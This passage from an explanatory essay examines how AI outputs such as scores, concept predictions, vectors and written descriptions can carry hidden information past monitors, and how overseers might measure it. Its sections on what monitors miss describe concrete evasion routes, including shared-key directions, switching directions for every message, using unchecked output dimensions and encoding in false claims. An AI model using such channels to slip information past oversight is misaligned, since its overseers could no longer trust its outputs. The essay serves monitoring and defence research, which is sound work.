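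For five features out of 10,000, k ln(n/k) is 38, but "of order" leaves out a constant factor. A more exact formula for random weights and noiseless sums predicts that the convex method succeeds half the time at about 53 sums. With 30 it almost always fails, and with 80 it almost always succeeds. In larger problems, the range over which failure turns into success is a smaller fraction of the number of sums. An overseer who approves additional scores one at a time could see no successful recovery for a long while, then see it succeed nearly every time after a modest increase. Failure below the transition doesn't prove safety, since a receiver with a better method may need fewer sums.

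### Choosing five features out of ten thousand

Only an information limit applies to every possible method. There are about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose five features from 10,000, so identifying the choice takes about 59.5 bits. At a power ratio of 100, each score carries at most 3.33 bits. Since 59.5 divided by 3.33 is 17.9, the receiver needs at least 18 scores, whatever decoder it uses. With 17, any system would identify the wrong set at least 4% of the time.

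The expression k log(n/k) comes from counting the bits needed to specify which k of n items were chosen. When n is much larger than k, this count is roughly k log₂(n/k), plus a smaller term proportional to k. If noise limits each sum to a fixed number of bits, the number of sums has to grow at least in proportion to the count.

At least 18 scores are needed, but 18 may not be enough, because capacity describes what the best codes achieve over very long messages, and 18 numbers are a short message. The scores would also carry less if they all used the same weights, because the receiver would get the same sum 18 times. Averaging them would raise the power ratio from 100 to 1,800, but together they would carry only 5.4 bits instead of 59.9.

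The receiver's computing power matters as well. The following figures assume that the weights are random and that every active feature has the value 1:

| How the receiver looks for the five features | Scores needed |
|---|---|
| Any method, power ratio 100 | At least 18 |
| Trying every set of five, power ratio 100 | 24 are enough for over 99% success |
| Convex method, no noise, values unknown to the receiver | About 53 for half the attempts, 80 for nearly all |
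| Testing each feature separately, power ratio 100 | About 250 for over 99% success |

Trying every set would take 26 years at a billion sets per second, so a receiver with ordinary resources needs considerably more than 24 scores. An overseer who relied on this difficulty would be assuming that nobody finds a faster method, whereas the limit of 18 holds without that assumption.

### Reading one feature at a time

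The simplest way to look for a feature is to measure how strongly the message points in its direction. The receiver multiplies each score by the corresponding weight and adds the products. If the feature is active, the sum is its own value plus cross-talk, the small contributions from other active features whose directions overlap with it. If the feature is inactive, the sum is only cross-talk.

With five active features and 100 scores, cross-talk typically gives an inactive feature a reading of about 0.22, well below 1. But there are 9,995 inactive features, and the highest of their readings will be around 0.86. The lowest reading among the five active features will be around 0.77, so the receiver will often pick a wrong feature. With 250 scores, the highest inactive reading is about 0.54 and the lowest active reading is about 0.85, so the receiver can nearly always separate the two groups.

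Vompa proves an accuracy guarantee for this linear read-out when the directions are random. For any fixed set of k active features out of n, the number of scores the guarantee requires grows in proportion to k log n. With five active features out of 10,000 and no noise, about 580 scores are enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, that every reading is within 0.5 of the true value. Vompa also reports 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of settings. Where recovery usually succeeded, a bell-curve approximation predicted the failure rate well, while the proven bound was conservative.

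Many more scores are needed if one fixed set of read-out weights must work for every possible combination of active features. Shi and colleagues report bounds by Garg and colleagues showing that the number of scores then grows almost as fast as k², where k is the number of active features. In some combinations, the overlaps all push a reading the same way, and the read-out has to work even for those. Doubling the number of active features from five to ten raises Vompa's figure from 580 to about 1,160, but it would quadruple a requirement that grows with k².

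Someone who wants to leak information cares mainly about getting most messages through, so the k log n growth is more relevant to an overseer than the k² result. The k² result limits only a linear receiver that must never fail, which makes it less reassuring than it may look.

### Turning sparse sums into a code

The sender can number its possible messages and assign a different set of directions to each one, rather than transmit real features of a document. Sparse regression codes, which Andrew Barron and Antony Joseph introduced around 2010, use this idea for ordinary communication over noisy channels. These codes divide a long list of directions into sections. To send a message, the sender picks the direction assigned to it in each section, adds those directions together, and transmits the resulting numbers.

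Picking one direction from each of five sections of 2,000 gives 2,000⁵ possible messages, or 54.8 bits. Choosing any five of the 10,000 directions would give 59.5 bits, but the sections make encoding and decoding simpler. Barron and Joseph proved that as such codes get longer, they can transmit reliably at any rate below ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits per number. They also found a practical decoder. A sender with enough numbers to transmit could therefore come close to the noise limit.

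### What a monitor misses

A monitor without the receiver's list of directions sees only the sums, which look much like ordinary noisy scores when the weights are random. It may detect that the scores vary more than they should, but it cannot identify which features they represent. The full list for 18 scores and 10,000 features contains 180,000 weights, but the sender and receiver can generate it from a short shared key instead of exchanging it. Two copies of the same model may already share suitable directions.

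A monitor could try to work out the directions from many messages. Shi and colleagues treat this as a separate problem that needs stronger assumptions than reading features whose directions are known. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activity from a few directions at a time. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which these autoencoders find the true features only if the features are extremely sparse. In another study they cite, autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well on several standard tests as fully trained ones. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that the monitor has found the directions the receiver uses. If the parties switch to a new list of directions for every message, the monitor has no fixed list to learn.

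Even a monitor that knows the directions can miss information if it uses only linear probes. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a single number that encodes two features as the first minus the second. Each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other. The receiver interprets 1 as the first feature, −1 as the second and 0 as neither. It makes a mistake only when both are on, which happens once in 10,000 messages. Yet the best linear probe can explain only half the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. The probe's mediocre score is therefore not evidence that the receiver has trouble reading them.

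Vompa argues that standard sparse autoencoders have a similar limitation, because they estimate all features in one step without going back to correct for cross-talk. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, can in principle make the repeated corrections that better recovery methods use, so a receiving model could read features that the monitor's autoencoder misses.

Checking only some of the features barely reduces how much information the sender can pass. If the monitor watches 100 of the 10,000 features, the sender can still choose any five of the other 9,900, which reduces the message by only 0.07 bits. If the monitor watches 5,000, the choice still carries 54.5 bits, and the minimum number of scores falls only from 18 to 17.

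The sender can hide much more if the monitor leaves whole dimensions of the output unchecked. Suppose the monitor examines three of the eight scores, and the sender knows which three. The sender can keep those three normal and use the other five, which carry up to 16.6 bits. The same holds if the monitor checks three combinations of the eight scores, because the sender can still vary the scores in five dimensions without changing any of those combinations.

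### From compressed sensing to neural networks

The same mathematics may explain how neural networks could represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. If a network represents features as directions in its internal activity, it can have only as many orthogonal directions as dimensions. But if only a few features are active at once, it can represent more of them by using nearly orthogonal directions and tolerating some interference between them.

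Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small artificial networks can learn to do this. In one test, they trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones along orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues describe a "phase change" between such arrangements, which is a change in what training produces and is different from the transition at which recovery starts to succeed.

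Larger networks also add features together, at least in some cases. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave an image model pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The model's internal activity for the combined picture was close to the sum of its activity for the other two. They found the same with photographs of a dog and a cat. This supports the idea that directions add up, although it doesn't show that there are more features than dimensions.

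Shi and colleagues review theory that also separates storing features from computing them. For a fixed number of active features, a layer can store which of n yes-or-no features are on using a number of dimensions that grows only with log n. To study computation, Adler and Shavit considered fixed-depth networks that must be able to compute any task in certain families, where each output indicates whether two particular inputs are both on. For n outputs, the width must grow at least as fast as √(n log n). Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need about 20 dimensions for storage but thousands of neurons for computation. A network built for one particular task could be smaller, so this bound applies to general-purpose designs, not to every possible sender.

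Training may not find a packed arrangement even when one exists. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to process 100 features. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. When training penalised large errors more heavily, the network spread its neurons across all 100 features. In one such solution, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features.

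### How much trained language models actually pack

Superposition became the leading explanation for neurons that seem to respond to several unrelated things, but evidence from 2026 suggests that most neurons in language models are easier to understand than researchers had thought. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a description of a model's computations in terms of neurons is about as sparse as one in terms of the directions that sparse autoencoders learn.

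In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the original evidence for superposition. In the best-known example, an image model seemed to hide information about cars in neurons that detect dogs, but no later part of the network read that combination. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

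Two November studies examined what neurons do as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, making the same contribution in two contexts that have little in common. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

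A small share of neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if each model's error may rise by 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This is consistent with the finding that most neurons have one main job, but a monitor who can understand each neuron may still have hundreds of thousands to consider for every token.

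Most of this evidence concerns individual neurons, and superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. In a transformer, each layer reads from a shared list of numbers called the residual stream and adds its results to it. A large model has many times more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the directions in which neurons write must overlap, even if each neuron has only one function. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models that use their full capacity to have superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This seems the most natural way to reconcile the two bodies of work, but it remains a hypothesis about what training produces.

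Readable neurons would make monitoring easier for an overseer who can see inside the model, because they provide a list of things to check. But they don't lower the limit on how much information the outgoing numbers can carry. A probe on the residual stream outputs a single weighted sum, so any feature whose direction overlaps with the probe's can affect the score. A tampered sender also doesn't have to use the directions that ordinary training produced, and can pack as much information into its scores as their precision and noise allow.

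## What concept scores and compressed descriptions have been found to leak

A few scores can leak information even when nobody has tampered with the network that produces them, because training rewards any use of the scores that improves the final answer. The clearest evidence comes from concept bottleneck models, a design that Koh and colleagues described in 2020. For example, one network takes a photograph of a bird and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for each concept on a list, such as red plumage or a pointed beak. A second network predicts the species from the scores alone. A person can read the scores to see what the model based its answer on, and correct any wrong scores.

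The first network is the sender and the second is the receiver, though neither was trained to get past a monitor. Each score's only approved purpose is to give the probability that its concept applies. Researchers can check for other information more directly here than in most narrow channels, because they know which concepts apply to each picture and can work out how accurate the second network would be if it used only those facts. Any accuracy beyond that must come from other information in the scores.

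### Irrelevant concepts that still predict the answer

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues had a model classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two scores, one for "this is a 3" and one for "this is a 4". The researchers then removed every 3 and 4 from the data, so the right answer to both questions was always no. The model was still right about 69% of the time, even though the scores should have been useless.

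The extra information was in the exact values of the scores. Scores of 0.02 and 0.0001 both mean "not a 3", but an 8 looks more like a 3 than a 1 does, so its score for 3 may be slightly higher. The second network can learn such patterns, even though the first network was trained only to recognise the concepts and not to help tell odd numbers from even ones.

Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test and added artificial tasks. They compared soft scores, which keep their exact values, with hard scores, which they cut to yes or no:

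| Task | Accuracy the concepts justify | Soft scores | Hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even, with no 3s or 4s | 50% | 67.3% | 50.5% |
| Odd or even, with all digits | 60% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| Four clusters of points | 50% | 85.6% | 49.5% |
| Points to which no concept ever applies | 50% | 98.1% | 47.4% |

The 60% in the second row is what a model could achieve without leakage. The concepts determine the answer for the 3s and 4s, which are about a fifth of the digits, and the model can only guess at the rest.

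The task with four clusters shows how the leak arises. From bottom to top, the clusters are labeled A, B, A and B. The concept is whether a point lies in the upper half. Each half contains one A cluster and one B cluster, so the concept alone doesn't help predict the label. But the concept score rises steadily with height, so a very low score indicates A, a fairly low one B, a fairly high one A and a very high one B. Rounding the score to yes or no merges the two clusters in each half, and accuracy falls to chance.

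These accuracies imply a minimum leak in bits. If the two labels are equally likely and the second model is right 98.1% of the time, at most 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads 1.9% of the time. The soft scores in the last row therefore carried at least 0.86 bits about the label. The correct yes-or-no answer carried none, because it never changed.

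Hard scores do not always remove the leak. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, note that Mahinpei and colleagues also found a leak with hard scores, though a weaker one. Detector mistakes may be one cause. If a detector for webbed feet wrongly outputs yes whenever the background contains water, its output reveals something about the background. Identifying one of the 200 species in a standard set of bird photographs takes fewer than 8 bits, but the set's 112 yes-or-no concepts could carry up to 112, which leaves plenty of room for such leaks.

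Cutting scores to yes or no can also destroy information that the overseer wants. In another task, the concept could not be determined for any example with one of the two labels, so the first network's uncertainty was a good predictor of the label. Yes-or-no scores gave only 51.9% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues recovered most of the loss by running the first network many times with random neurons switched off and averaging its yes-or-no answers. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the four clusters stayed at 49.7%. Averaging the soft scores instead brought the leak back, with 83.7% accuracy on the clusters. Averaging yes-or-no answers worked well in these tests but doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks, because the average of 100 answers could carry as much information as a score rounded to two decimals.

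### Putting a number on the leak

Accuracy is an indirect measure. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the mutual information between the label y and the soft scores for someone who already has the hard ones:

I(y; soft | hard) = H(y | hard) − H(y | soft, hard)

For the four clusters, H(y | hard) is 1 bit, and the 85.6% accuracy implies that H(y | soft, hard) is at most 0.6 bits, so the leakage is at least 0.4 bits. The definition also counts genuine uncertainty about a concept as leakage, so a high value does not prove that the scores contain improper information.

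Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find where a leak occurs. They first build a tree that sorts examples by their yes-or-no concepts until those concepts can't separate the examples any further. Then they check whether the exact scores can split any of the final groups. If a group splits, they estimate its leakage by how much the split reduces uncertainty. An overseer might learn, for instance, that the leak affects only a few similar-looking species.

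Makonnen and colleagues estimate the same kind of quantity with two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also uses the soft scores. The leakage estimate is the difference between the classifiers' average prediction losses. They tested this method on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information went into the scores. The estimates generally fell as they reduced that information, most consistently when the classifiers were XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees. But the sizes of the estimates varied between classifiers, and a few were negative, which is impossible for true leakage. These results support using the method to compare models, but not to set an upper limit on leakage, because the estimate can be too low if the second classifier fails to decode something in the scores.

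*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage separately for each concept. Concepts-task leakage is how much more information the model's score for a concept carries about the label than the true concept does, divided by the label's entropy. If the label has two equally likely values, its entropy is 1 bit, so a score that carries 0.5 bits about the label when the true concept carries 0.2 has a leakage of 0.3. Interconcept leakage is a similar measure for pairs of concepts. It occurs, for example, when the score for red plumage reveals more about beak shape than red plumage itself does. If the model's score carries less information than the true concept, the paper counts the leakage as zero.

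Both measures stayed close to zero for models with hard scores. An earlier measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was similar for those models and for models that leaked heavily. Leakage about the label was generally the larger of the two kinds.

Ordinary accuracy tests missed these leaks. In one comparison, two models were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the label. Parisini and colleagues then replaced all the predicted scores with the true concepts. One model lost no accuracy, while the other's fell to 30 percentage points below that of a model trained on the true concepts. The second model depended on information that the true concepts do not contain. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and its score for tumour grade might also encode signs that the cancer has spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would then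 change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

Measuring concepts one at a time or in pairs can still miss a leak. Suppose two scores each have a random-looking last digit, and the label is "yes" exactly when both digits are odd or both are even. The label can't be predicted from either score alone, so the concepts-task leakage is zero for both, but it can be predicted perfectly from the two together. An estimate based on all the scores at once could detect this. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a pattern, but a sender that has been tampered with could use it deliberately.

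### What different designs lose when someone corrects them

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark where the exact rule connecting concepts to labels is known. Models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two types by features such as head or foot shape. The study covers the standard concept bottleneck model and three variants. The concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution, and ECBM learns to detect concepts and predict labels together.

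The following figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after the researchers corrected concepts with their true values. They are averages over tests that corrected up to one concept, up to three, or all of them:

| Source of the concepts | Standard | Concept embedding | ProbCBM | ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | +7.4 | +4.6 | +1.7 | −0.2 |
| What people would list from a sample | +6.9 | +2.1 | −1.4 | +3.1 |
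| The same list, labelled by an image model | −14.7 | 0.0 | −3.5 | −16.3 |
| A list written by a language model | −7.7 | −0.2 | −6.2 | −16.2 |
| Single words chosen by an image model | −4.8 | −0.2 | −5.5 | −14.3 |

In the last three rows, where software labelled or chose the concepts, correcting the models with true information generally made them less accurate. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced each model's concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. This changed none of the yes-or-no answers, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. The models had therefore been relying on the exact scores, which any correction erases.

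The table shows how much a model depends on leaked information, which can differ from how much its scores contain. The concept embedding model seems almost immune, but Skirzyński and colleagues explain that it needed corrections for only about 5% of robots. Its embeddings, which are lists of numbers, can contain a lot of information that nobody requested. In the second row, people's lists left out some kinds of feet, yet a probe trained on robots with those feet could tell from the embeddings with 99% accuracy whether their feet were pointed or flat.

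### An argument for keeping the leak

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against removing this information because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. If a list omits scales, for example, a model without leakage cannot reliably recognise reptiles. In a test with bird photographs and only 22 concepts, a model with almost no leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time. A hybrid with 500 unnamed numbers alongside the concept scores reached 73.3% and detected the concepts almost equally well.

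Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out about the label, and if the information about each concept stays in a separate part that a person can change. The first condition is easy to encourage by penalising the model during training when it predicts the wrong label even though every concept has its true value. The second is harder to enforce directly, but the same penalty seemed to achieve it. With the penalty, the hybrid became more accurate when people corrected its concepts. On average, 4.3 of the five numbers it weighted most heavily for each species were also in the top five of the model with little leakage, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

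This is a good argument for someone who wants accurate predictions that a person can adjust, but it offers little to an overseer who wants to limit hidden information. "Benign" here means that the extra numbers don't interfere with corrections, and nobody knows what those 500 numbers contain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That seems too strong for a model with hard scores, because the concepts fully determine its prediction even if they are not enough to make it correct.

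### How much text one vector can hold

The unnamed numbers in such hybrids resemble the internal vectors of a language model, which have thousands of entries. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single vector can hold. They left a language model unchanged and, for each text separately, adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. The longest text reproduced this way was 1,568 tokens, about 30 times the length of the 50-token summary in the earlier example.

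The limit depended on how hard the text was for the model to predict, not on its length. Predictable text needs fewer bits per token, so more of it fits. The result is also consistent with the counting limit, since a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could hold 65,536 bits, and 1,568 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 need at most about 27,000.

Kuratov and colleagues report that ordinary compression methods, in which a trained network compresses text in one pass, typically manage no more than about ten tokens per vector without loss. The much higher figure comes from a separate search for each text, which a determined sender could run with access to the receiver's model. It does not mean that a vector produced in normal use contains a whole document. An overseer worried about tampering should plan for the higher figure, though noise or rounding would reduce it.

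### Describing a vector in words

A person cannot read the thousands of numbers in a language model's internal vectors, so researchers have tried to turn them into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training two copies of a language model to do this. The verbalizer writes a short description of a vector from inside the original model, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain most of the information in the vector.

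They measure success as the share of the variation between vectors that the reconstructions reproduce. Always guessing the average vector would score 0, and perfect copies would score 1. They first train the pair on another model's summaries of the text behind each vector, which gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They then train the verbalizer by rewarding descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, which raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

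The descriptions can disclose things that nobody asked about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the language model Qwen3-8B to identify each essay writer's native language, first from the essay and then from descriptions of four to eight of Qwen's internal vectors as it read the essay. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every phrasing of the question.

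Descriptions can also reveal what a model has been trained to conceal. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The prompts did not contain the word, but the descriptions contained it at 12–25% of the positions checked, and contained another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%. Models with different secrets received identical prompts, so the descriptions must have drawn on the models' internal activity.

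All of this appears in plain words, so a monitor who reads the descriptions can notice it more easily than a private code.

### Why a private code could develop

The verbalizer is the sender, the reconstructor is the receiver, and the person who reads the text is the monitor. Training rewards the pair only for accurate reconstruction, so if mentioning a violin made the reconstructor produce the right vector for tax law, the verbalizer would get the same reward as for writing "tax law". Torrielli and colleagues report that the publicly released verbalizers write up to 150 tokens per vector. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 150 tokens could hold about 2,500 bits, which leaves plenty of room for a code.

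The text stays readable because training on summaries gives the pair a shared starting point in ordinary English, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving far from that style. Some early runs without the training on summaries produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough further training would probably lead to a hidden code, though they have not seen this in their main runs.

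They tested for a code by changing the wording of descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor, which should break any code based on exact words or their order. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them and translating the text into French each reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow over training. Rewriting the text to remove contradictions or cutting it to a few sentences caused a larger drop, but those changes also remove ordinary information.

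This is good evidence against a code in the wording, but a code could also be in the claims. Suppose the verbalizer names one king whenever it describes a legal document and another whenever it describes a letter, though neither king appears in any of the texts. A person would dismiss both names as mistakes, but the reconstructor could learn what they mean, and translating the description into French wouldn't remove the names.

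The descriptions contain many false claims, and some of them help the reconstructor. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones hurt reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false claims. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records might name a chronicle that the text never mentions, but the name still helps identify the subject. The pattern was noisy, and a related mistake can help in this way without any private code.

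*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) tested two autoencoders using the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one started on normal summaries and the other on deliberately false ones. After training, the second had a reconstruction score of 0.68, almost equal to the first's 0.70, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also reduced the share of the first autoencoder's claims that were plausible from 21% to 7.6%.

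The post offers two explanations. The false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and this may be enough to rebuild most of the vector. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that last word, reached 0.67. Alternatively, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor has learned to read, which would be hidden information in the sense used here. The final-paragraph result favours the first explanation but does not rule out the second. Replacing each false claim with a different false claim on the same theme could help separate them. If the reconstruction got much worse, the particular mistakes must have carried information.

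### Better descriptions and their limits

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the vector, not that the description is true. A library's shelf mark similarly identifies a book without describing its contents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In a description of a half-finished rhyme, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions into vectors and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave more odd ones. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the model's choice, but not that this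 proves it is a belief about rewards, since the added vector might work like a new instruction. The descriptions can still be useful despite this objection, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to suggest explanations that they then check by other methods. But the objection does mean that a person and the reconstructor can get different information from the same text.

In November, Bazzani and Mossing reported an improved verbalizer that gets information from 28 layers of the model instead of one, along with a summary of the model's activity at earlier positions in the text. In a short final stage of training, another language model rewards true claims and penalises false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, and results on most other tests improved or stayed about the same. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague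 and hedged. Rewarding truth makes it harder to build a code out of false claims, but a verbalizer could still signal something by choosing which true claims to include.

They also found that results on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of training. Over the next 400, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became less informative about when a book was written and which methods the model had used to solve mathematics problems. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced these details with others that help the reconstructor more. The new details could be readable, such as quotations from the original text, so the decline doesn't prove that the verbalizer was using a private code. Still, a rising reconstruction score is poor evidence that a human reader is learning more.

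## Measuring hidden information by what different readers can do with it

If a description helps a reconstructor more than it helps a person, that difference is a clue that the description contains hidden information. Overseers can measure the difference without the cover distribution, which they rarely know for a language model's reasoning or summaries.

Overseers often ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues point out that such checks can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal and can flag strange wording that is a harmless by-product of training. They quote some oddly worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model and consider it unclear whether the wording encodes anything.

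One proposed method is to give the same message to two readers and compare how much it helps each of them answer a question. The first reader, the receiver, may know a code, while the second, the sentinel, is a trusted reader of similar ability that does not know it. If the message helps the receiver much more, it probably contains something the sentinel cannot read. The overseer needs a question with a known right answer but does not need a record of honest messages.

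### Information that a particular reader can use

Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard a message is to read. Replacing every letter of a text by a fixed, reversible rule removes none of its information, but a reader who can't work out the rule can no longer use it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed usable information, a measure that depends on the reader.

Let Y be the fact to predict, X what the reader already has, and Z the message. The reader gives each possible answer a probability, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right one. Giving the right answer 100% costs nothing, 50% costs 1 bit, and 25% costs 2 bits. For a class of readers V, let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average loss that any reader in the class can achieve without the message, and H_V(Y|X,Z) the lowest with it. The usable information is the difference:

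I_V(Z→Y|X) = H_V(Y|X) − H_V(Y|X,Z)

In the earlier example, a sender used "Regards" and "Thanks" to hint at a yes-or-no fact. Without the message, a reader can do no better than give each answer 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. A reader who sees the message and knows the code has an average loss of 0.541 bits, so the usable information is 0.459 bits, the same as the mutual information. A reader who doesn't know which sign-off goes with which answer still has to give each answer 50%, so the message contains no usable information for that reader.

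A reader who had the code backwards would do worse with the message than without it. The definition therefore requires the class to include readers that ignore the message, so usable information can't be negative. If the class includes every possible reader, usable information equals mutual information.

Processing a message can increase its usable information, though it can never increase its mutual information with a fact. Translating a French message into English adds no Shannon information, but it helps a reader who knows only English. Written reasoning can help in the same way when it includes a calculation that the reader could not do unaided.

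Anwar and colleagues extend the measure to any utility function u(y, c), the score a reader gets for responding c when the right answer is y. If U_V is the best average score that a reader in the class can achieve, the usable information becomes:

I_V(Z→Y|X) = U_V(Y|X,Z) − U_V(Y|X)

Scoring readers by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer reproduces the original measure. Scoring them by accuracy instead gives a gain in percentage points. The reader who knows the sign-off code goes from being right half the time to five times in six, a gain of 33 points. The researchers use accuracy in their experiments, partly because probabilities from different language models are hard to compare and depend on style.

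### The steganographic gap

The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

It has the same units as the utility function. Dividing it by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap with no units:

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

The normalised gap is the share of the receiver's gain that the sentinel doesn't get. It is 0 when the message helps both readers equally and 1 when it doesn't help the sentinel at all.

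In one of their tests, a model works out whether a coin ends up heads or tails after a series of flips. The researchers trained one version of the model, the receiver, to reason with four codewords, two for each side of the coin. They trained another, the sentinel, with only two of the four. They then gave the receiver's reasoning to both. It raised the receiver's accuracy by 0.52, or 52 percentage points, and the sentinel's by 0.37. The raw gap is 0.15, and dividing by 0.52 gives a normalised gap of 0.29, which means the reasoning helped the sentinel 29% less than it helped the receiver.

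The figure of 0.52 is slightly higher than the definition allows. Always giving the more common answer would be right at least half the time, so the best possible reader could gain at most 0.50. Without the reasoning, the receiver must have been slightly less accurate than that simple rule. This can happen because prompting a model measures how well it did, which can fall short of the best it could do.

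The normalised gap should always be read alongside the raw one. Suppose a message in the earlier insurance example reveals the diagnosis in a code the sentinel cannot read at all. The normalised gap is 1 under any utility function that rewards knowing the answer. The raw gap is only 1 percentage point of accuracy, or 0.08 bits with logarithmic scoring, but it is worth $1,000 in profit per applicant to the insurer. An overseer who looked only at accuracy might dismiss the leak as trivial.

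### What knowing the right answers adds

The gap test is consistent with the finding of Pandey and colleagues that someone who knows the message frequencies learns nothing more by watching the receiver's actions, because the overseer in the gap test also knows the right answer for each message and can therefore count how often each reader is correct.

The gap can also reveal a code that depends on a shared key. An overseer would miss such a code if they only compared messages with the private facts, but if they can run the receiver with its key, they can detect the code from the receiver's answers.

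This makes the test most sensitive to information that affects decisions. A single bit that settles the answer can produce the largest possible gap, while a long hidden text irrelevant to the question produces none. With classical tests, short hidden messages are generally harder to detect than long ones. Anwar and colleagues regard this difference as an advantage for safety, which it is when the threat is known. It is less helpful against the strategic sender described by Schroeder de Witt, which may leak a fact that the overseer never thought to ask about.

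### Trying the measure on known codes

The researchers tested the gap on codes they created themselves, since current models have limited ability to hide information. In the simplest test, the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote out its reasoning for school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions from many fields, and the coin task. The receiver, the same model, got the original reasoning. The sentinel got a copy in which a simple letter-substitution cipher scrambled each word with a certain probability. Both had to answer without any reasoning of their own.

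When the sentinel was also a copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no scrambling to 1 with every word scrambled. The 0 is guaranteed, apart from chance variation, because identical readers were reading identical text. The smooth rise is more informative, because it means the gap can measure how much of a text the sentinel can't use, as well as whether there is any part it can't use.

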